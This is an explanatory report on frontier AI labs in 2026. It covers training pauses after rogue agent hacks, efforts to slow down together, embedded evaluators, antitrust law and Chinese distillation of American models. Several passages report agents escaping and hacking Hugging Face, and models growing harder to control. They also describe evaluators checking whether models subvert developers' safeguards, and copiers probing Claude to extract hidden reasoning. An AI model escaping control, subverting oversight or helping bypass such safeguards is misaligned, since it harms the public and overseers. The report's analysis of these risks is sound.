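Anthropic's position on pausing also shifted over the summer. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, it argued that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue work on its most capable models. At the end of the month, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Both statements can be true, since the pause was partial. But given its length, the company may well have been pausing some work while arguing that it didn't need to pause work on its best models. Starting in April, it had also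 moved about 150 product engineers to security work, a sacrifice that the number of paused days doesn't measure.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total, but estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This extra computing will still be needed long after the pauses end.

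The effect on its products was less visible. OpenAI released the first Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest reinforcement learning run and just over six weeks after admitting responsibility for the attack. The model came from the company's biggest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The September pause did not cover ChatGPT or the service for software developers, so OpenAI could keep earning money from them.

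Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, while the largest run was on hold, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting. The count doesn't show how large or useful the experiments were, but it suggests that much of the research continued in other forms. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars, which gave them strong reasons both to keep releasing products and to avoid another break-in.

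### Can a lab stop when it needs to?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI showed that a lab can slow down without waiting for its rivals. It paused in the summer while Anthropic was still arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks on its own and still kept its place at the frontier, releasing a leading model soon afterwards. Together, the pauses took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, roughly a third, though each covered only part of the company's work.

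Critics can point out that both of OpenAI's training pauses came after agents had escaped. The company chose what to stop, judged when it was safe to resume, and on both occasions told the public afterwards that training had stopped or restarted. Its general commitment leaves it the same freedom, because it promises to slow or stop work on systems it is "unable to sufficiently safeguard" but decides for itself which systems those are. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for ways to coordinate pacing across labs and countries.

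The favourable reading is convincing for pauses of a few weeks to fix known faults. It is much less convincing for faults that nobody yet knows how to fix, because neither company has had to give up a large part of its lead while waiting for a solution. In November, employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the lab or stop training more advanced ones, but neither had announced that it would do so for its whole next generation of models.

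## The attempt by rival labs to slow down together

A lab that pauses alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, has to consider how far its rivals will get in the meantime. In July, 1,171 employees of the labs signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that competition deters companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Over the next five months, the heads of several labs endorsed the idea of slowing down, and six companies signed an accord at the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside assessors examine their work, but no lab announced an agreement with a rival to delay anything.

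### From a staff letter to the White House

Senior people from competing companies signed the letter, including OpenAI research leaders Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, the top scientists of Anthropic and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. They asked only for the *option* to buy time, so someone who saw no need to slow down yet could still sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company.

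That same month, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would act as a gate for frontier models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer who distrusts the labs, objects that rich companies can afford such a gate more easily than newcomers.

On 12 September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. When they do this with little or no human involvement, it is called *recursive self-improvement*. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that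 he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast.

Amodei had a better argument for slowing down now than there was in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so safety researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

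He proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone.

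Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis all expressed support. Altman went further and pledged that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Endorsing the other steps committed nobody to anything, because those steps depended on governments, and the two that mattered most were unwilling. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance.

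On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted independent auditors, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and an auditor can report on how a company manages its risks without having any say over how fast it develops its models. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* observed that the companies still largely decide what outsiders see and what reaches the public.

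### What the evaluators can do

Embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. By mid-October the company had given six researchers from METR laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell the public if it thinks a removal is unjustified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's consent to publish them.

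Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. Large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of practice, while six researchers will struggle just to read what a frontier lab produces. He is probably right that they will miss a good deal, but METR's earlier doubts about Anthropic's research threshold show that a small team can reach an unwelcome conclusion.

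Another concern is whether the evaluators are independent. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture 1 billion dollars over five years, but Tom's Guide describes that figure as the minimum each company expects to invest in AI safety over that period. The American Conservative also objects that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That tie is relevant, but METR's readiness to question Anthropic in public suggests that it is not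 deferential to the company.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to have six people work inside the company for four months to assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' safeguards, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and approves of the choice of assessors, but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

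The evaluators make it much harder for a lab to hide a problem or misreport a pause, but neither company has given them the power to stop a training run.

### Six weeks, fourteen days and ninety days

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei described what Anthropic was doing to slow its own work. He presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

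The best known step is Anthropic's delay of pre-training by at least six weeks, which it says it will extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work and plans to move more than 100 others, though small-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

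Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since no outsider saw the original November date. But the post points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. METR's researchers might also be able to check when training starts.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The table compares each delay he discusses with those leads, taking "a few months" to mean three.

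| Delay | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Six weeks (pre-training delay) | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 60 days (proposed law) | 66% | 33% | 16% |
| 90 days (proposed law) | 99% | 49% | 25% |

These are upper estimates of the time lost, because other work continues during each delay. Even so, Anthropic could lose nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, which is a significant sacrifice. But six weeks is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

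A six-week delay is also small compared with the recent speed-up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the company stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. At the bottom of METR's range, it would make about 60 weeks' worth, which is still more than a year's progress at the old pace.

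Each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it says it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, so researchers can use the time to study the new model. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days after each large gain in capability. A qualified agency could extend that wait.

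A fixed wait has little effect when new models take a long time to build, but a large one if AI makes building them very fast. Suppose each generation of models does the research for the next. If that research takes 120 days, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 180 days and cuts the number of generations per year by a third. If AI shortens the research to 10 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 70 days and cuts the number by six sevenths. However fast the research, a lab can't complete more than about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or about four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow about 26. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparison fits, though 14 days is too short to slow fast research much.

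The rule also requires someone to separate safety research from capability research, which is hard because a technique that makes a model more reliable can serve both. A lab could also avoid the legal wait by training many slightly better models, none of which counts as a large gain. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei mentions evaluators who could judge whether a project counts as safety work, but that he doesn't say anyone checks compliance with Anthropic's 14 days.

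OpenAI published its own statement on 30 November, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. According to Tech Trenches, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. The statement gave no threshold or timetable.

### What the other labs did meanwhile

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's plan, contrasts these releases with Anthropic's delay. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

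Releases are poor evidence of whether a company has slowed down, because they reflect training that started months earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, although it later put the general release of some newer models on hold until it could detect misuse better. The start date of Google's next large training run would be better evidence, but outsiders can't see it. The releases do show that Anthropic's most capable rivals were close enough to take advantage of a delay.

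Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, which did not require them to slow down. No Chinese lab signed it. The only formal step that involves China is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline could help two governments respond to an accident, but it does not limit what their companies build.

### Why the labs can't simply agree to wait

American antitrust law discourages the most obvious solution, an agreement between labs to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and they can treat agreements to limit output the same way. In other cases, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement between two labs to hold back better models could look very much like an agreement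 to limit output.

The labs would presumably say they wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but that might not protect them under antitrust law. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1978, a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe.

The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements, so a lab may delay its own training and announce the delay publicly. Congress may also order all labs to wait, and companies may lobby together for such a law. These rules help explain why the attempt to slow down together has consisted of separate promises and appeals to the government. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

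Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the fear of an antitrust lawsuit can deter labs from cooperating even when the suit would fail. He lists kinds of cooperation that could reduce risk, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents, sharing computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause development if a model breaches safety thresholds. Antitrust authorities might suspect the labs of restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging sensitive commercial information. Until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines which recognised that competitors sometimes need to collaborate.

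Felstead proposes that Congress create legal protection for safety cooperation, modelled on existing arrangements for information sharing and joint research. He also suggests that regulators publish guidance on what labs may do. Guidance would be quicker, but it wouldn't bind a court or stop a private company from suing, so a lab considering a long pause with its rivals would probably want a statute.

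Embedded evaluators could ease one of these difficulties. Labs that want to verify each other's pauses would normally have to exchange training dates and details of unreleased models, which is information a cartel would want. An evaluator could see that information and report only whether each company had paused as promised. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, since companies could use it to agree on prices or divide up customers. It is less persuasive if the exemption is narrow, covering only pauses tied to published safety thresholds and requiring a regulator or evaluator to be present.

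### Is the plan a cartel?

Il Foglio sees Amodei's plan as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. A constraint that a company imposes only on itself is a burden, but it can become an advantage if the state also imposes it on competitors. The newspaper argues that Anthropic plays both parts in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists", where smugglers and preachers can both gain from a ban on alcohol sales.

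David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge before the essays appeared. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", meaning that the company was trying to shape rules for its own benefit. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei believe what they say. Albergotti may be right, but a sincere proposal can still make its author richer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the concern may be genuine but objects that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to help set.

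Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a small model would be exempt. Tech Trenches answers that a newcomer would face the same costs as it approached the frontier, with a fraction of the money. That is true of the costs of testing and evaluators, but training a leading system is already so expensive that the extra cost may not decide who can compete. The waiting period could even help companies that are behind. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's own trial, only the leader would have to wait.

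A leaked draft bill gives the critics better evidence. In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting the bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 1 billion dollars in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise the language on state law, and in November Amodei wrote that federal rules should be a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with the regulations. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with both positions. How far Anthropic has moved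 will be clearer when it supports an actual bill.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei would give a few officials power over AI without explaining how to keep them honest. The danger is real, but leaving the decision to the labs gives the same power to people with a financial stake in the outcome. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

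### Too slow for the race with China, or too fast for safety?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. A mandatory wait for American labs would give Chinese developers time to catch up, and would do so again with every new generation. On the least favourable assumptions, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, and about six 60-day waits would use up a twelve-month lead.

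Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means, with tighter controls on advanced chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. This could preserve the American lead if the controls work and chips remain the main obstacle for Chinese developers. It also makes his third step harder, because China has little reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. The Global Times has already described the plan as an attempt to do that.

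Bauschard questions how much the lead matters. He thinks Amodei doesn't adequately support his claim that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. Military domination also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances, so a slightly better model doesn't guarantee it. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. His argument weakens the case for racing, but a government that is unsure how much a lead matters may still prefer to keep one.

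Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Amodei thinks a ban is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that AI can be built safely, that it has great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not get it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

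The two sides are closer than they appear. Amodei's fifth principle would let the authorities block the training or use of any model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. If nobody knew how to make such a model safe, this would amount to a ban until someone did. But he leaves an agency to set the thresholds, so his plan could be nearly as strict as Casar's or hardly constrain anyone. The remaining disagreement is about who must act first. Under a ban, the dangerous systems stay illegal until lawmakers lift it, while under Amodei's plan a lab can proceed unless an official finds its safeguards inadequate.

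### Testing the "race to the top"

Amodei justifies Anthropic's presence at the frontier with what he calls a *race to the top*. He argues that a company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds shows its rivals that they could do the same. It publishes its safety methods, and they adopt them. It also attracts people who care about safety, which puts pressure on competitors who want to hire the same people. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

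Embedded evaluators offer a fair test of the labs' attempt to coordinate. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment the same day Anthropic announced it, and OpenAI signed its first agreements about nine weeks later. That is fast for a practice that lets outsiders look at a company's secrets. But OpenAI had its own reasons to act. It had just apologised for an attack by its agents and signed an accord that called for outside auditors. Its version was also weaker than Anthropic's.

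The theory predicts that some practices will spread more easily than others. Job applicants and customers can see that a lab has evaluators, and a rival can add them without falling behind. A lab that delays loses part of its lead, and most customers would rather have the better model. Many other safety frameworks followed Anthropic's, but even Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its new training delay is too recent to tell whether rivals will follow it, and a rival that could take the lead by continuing to train has a strong reason not to delay.

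Mowshowitz doubts that this is a good bargain even when rivals adopt the safety practices. Anthropic encourages its rivals to compete on safety, but competition from its models also pushes them to build more powerful systems, and he thinks its safety standard is still badly inadequate. The strategy reduces risk overall only if the safety practices Anthropic spreads prevent more harm than its extra speed causes, and nobody has measured either effect. Amodei has asked Congress for a law, which suggests that he doesn't expect Anthropic's example alone to slow frontier development.

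## Copying a model by training on its answers

A common objection to slowing down American labs is that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up. One way to do so is distillation, in which they train their own models on the answers of stronger American ones. The owners of the stronger models sell these answers to customers, so distillation doesn't require breaking in to steal the weights. An owner can close accounts it distrusts, but when a customer asks for a computer program, the owner can't easily tell whether the customer wants to use the program or to train a competing model on it.

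In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese labs of copying their models in this way on a very large scale, and three US security agencies made similar accusations. China's government rejected the accusations. The dispute is relevant to whether a lab can control who uses its model and how far behind its rivals stay.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the model that learns from it the *student*. Someone copying a model sends the teacher many prompts, saves its answers, and then trains the student on the pairs of prompts and answers.

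Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the student gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the tokens the teacher wrote become more likely. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training tries to make the following number, the *loss*, as small as possible:

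L = − Σ log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum has one term for each token in the teacher's answer. Each term depends on the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens in the answer. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the teacher answers "Canberra". If the student assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, the token adds about 1.6 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only about 0.1. After enough examples, the student also answers new prompts much as the teacher would.

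A lab that distills its own model can learn more from each prompt than an outsider can. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that includes leading American labs, such a lab may also have access to the teacher's internal probabilities and activations (the numbers its network computes on the way to an answer). If the teacher gives "glad" a probability of 0.5 and "happy" 0.4, the lab can train the student on both numbers. An outsider sees only the word the teacher wrote, and would need many answers to estimate the probabilities.

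Averaged over many answers, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Imitation alone can therefore bring a student close to its teacher but can't make it better. To surpass the teacher, the copier needs another method, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions it can check. It can also use the teacher's grades as rewards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria.

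### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

A modern model often writes out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before it answers a hard question. These steps are especially useful to someone copying the model. If the student sees only the answer to 17 × 24, it learns that this one question goes with 408. A trace might include the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. Each step adds its own terms to the loss and is easier to predict from the previous step than the answer is from the question. The student also practises a method that works for other numbers.

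Labs therefore usually hide the full trace from customers, and copiers look for ways to make the model reveal it. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a lab that sent more than twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different approach. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab needed only a few approaches to work, and it used those in a larger campaign.

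### Why safeguards may not carry over

Training on a closed model's answers does not copy the filters and account checks around it. The copy can learn to refuse requests from the original model's refusals, but only if the training data includes them. Someone who wants a more useful model can delete every refusal before training, leaving nothing in the data that teaches the copy to refuse.

Copiers mostly ask about programming, but that may not make the models they train much safer. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. The company gives no figures, and it has an interest in presenting copying as a danger to the public as well as to its business. But the finding is plausible, because people who learn to work through hard problems in one field can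 often use the skill in another.

Anthropic's September report overstates the case when it says safeguards "do not transfer", because the copying lab can train its own model to refuse requests. But the lab, rather than Anthropic, chooses what that model refuses. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude write acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. If the copying lab publishes its model's weights, anyone who downloads them can change what the model refuses.

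### Anthropic's counts

In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one prompt and its answer. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is by far the best known of the three but accounted for about 1 per cent of the total.

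Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. When Anthropic closes one account, another replaces it. Anthropic said it identified the labs from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. For Moonshot, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff.

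The September report attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 3.4 million to Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) in 17 days, and 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi in 20 days. These five campaigns total about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. DeepSeek's July campaign averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February.

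Anthropic says more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts carried Alibaba's traffic at its peak, when it reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It would be misleading to divide the total of 151 million exchanges by 3,500, which gives about 43,000 per account, because the 3,500 accounts are those used on the busiest days. Anthropic also describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had banned. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the American think tank SCSP, recounts that Anthropic had already linked almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba in June. If Alibaba used that many from May to July, the average falls to about 6,000. The table gives averages for cases in which the counts of exchanges and accounts cover the same activity.

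| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February disclosure) | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | period not given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak, one day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
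| Zhipu, ten days of reasoning extraction | 770,000 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |

At their peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged more requests in a day than accounts in the February disclosure averaged over a whole campaign, and an alert developer can spot that. But Moonshot's accounts averaged only about six requests a day, fewer than many office workers send, so a limit on each account would not have caught them. A lab with enough accounts can make each one look ordinary, so Anthropic has to find accounts that act together.

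The exchanges can look ordinary too. In February, Anthropic described a telltale pattern of similar prompts arriving tens of thousands of times. By the summer, Moonshot and DeepSeek were allegedly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's replies as their own models' work and saving at least some for training. Customers ask about many different things, so their requests are less likely to form a pattern. Anthropic says the forwarded requests also exposed sensitive information, including surveillance data from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese army, who thought he was using Kimi, and working passwords for a Russian government database from a DeepSeek customer.

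These relayed conversations make the totals harder to interpret. Some exchanges served customers and may never have been used for training, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean data it had already collected. The totals are precise, but their attribution to particular companies is less certain because the labs share resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

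### Accusations from Washington and OpenAI

In an April memo, the White House accused actors based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The targets included OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude.

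The advisory supports Anthropic's account but may not be independent of it, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The agencies named StepFun, which Anthropic did not, but omitted Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are among the seven labs Anthropic has accused.

On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw about 16,000 requests using one technique, from more than 4,000 users. It later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users, and said it had shut the campaign down by 28 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. Nobody had broken into a database or read other customers' conversations. OpenAI couldn't tell whether everyone involved belonged to one group, but it linked a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI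 Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

Moonshot is unlikely to have used most of the results to train Kimi K3, although Business Today suggests it might have. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, and OpenAI saw only low volumes until the surge eight days later. Any large effect would have to show up in a later model.

### How well the defences work

Anthropic tries to stop copying in several ways. It looks for accounts that act together, asks suspicious users to prove their identity and runs classifiers that detect extraction attempts. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning, and newer models restrict how new accounts can alter a conversation midway. These measures also affect legitimate customers, and Anthropic warned developers that they might have to adjust software that rewrites earlier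 parts of a conversation.

In October the company said early results showed that its safeguards had cut the data copiers could harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). It said the safeguards wrongly blocked fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. It also said that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is also a reduction of 90 to 99 per cent.

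Whether such a cut is enough depends on where in the range it falls. If it applied evenly to the 190 million exchanges in the September report, a 90 per cent cut would leave 19 million, more than the February total that Anthropic called industrial in scale. A 99 per cent cut would leave about 2 million. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a student could improve significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the smaller cut might slow a copier without stopping it. Anthropic also can't count copying it doesn't detect, so a fall in detected copying could partly reflect copiers getting better at hiding.

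Better defences at one lab can also send copiers to another. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. In late October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. The report cites anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cautions that nobody has published logs or training data to support it. It fits Anthropic's account of Zhipu, however. If copiers can choose among several models of similar quality, how much they can learn depends largely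 on the lab with the weakest defences.

The labs therefore have good reason to share what they know. OpenAI shared its findings about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum and the government, and Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working together. They have cooperated on this more readily than on slowing down, probably because a lab gives up little by warning a competitor and doesn't have to delay its own products.

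The sale of conversation logs is harder to stop. Some resellers save their customers' exchanges with Claude, often without the customers' knowledge, and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts this way, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a company with no obvious link to it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that the original users may be legitimate. In that case the lab sees nothing unusual, since the copying starts only after the conversation has ended. Hiding the model's reasoning still helps, because a log contains only what the service returned, but the lab can't hide the final answer the customer paid for.

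A lab can avoid most of this copying by not selling the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Few companies can afford to withhold all their best models from the general public.

### Denials, and a charge of hypocrisy

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound". According to Tom's Hardware, China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

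The companies have said much less. IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A company that wanted to refute the charge could let an outsider examine its training data, though silence isn't an admission.

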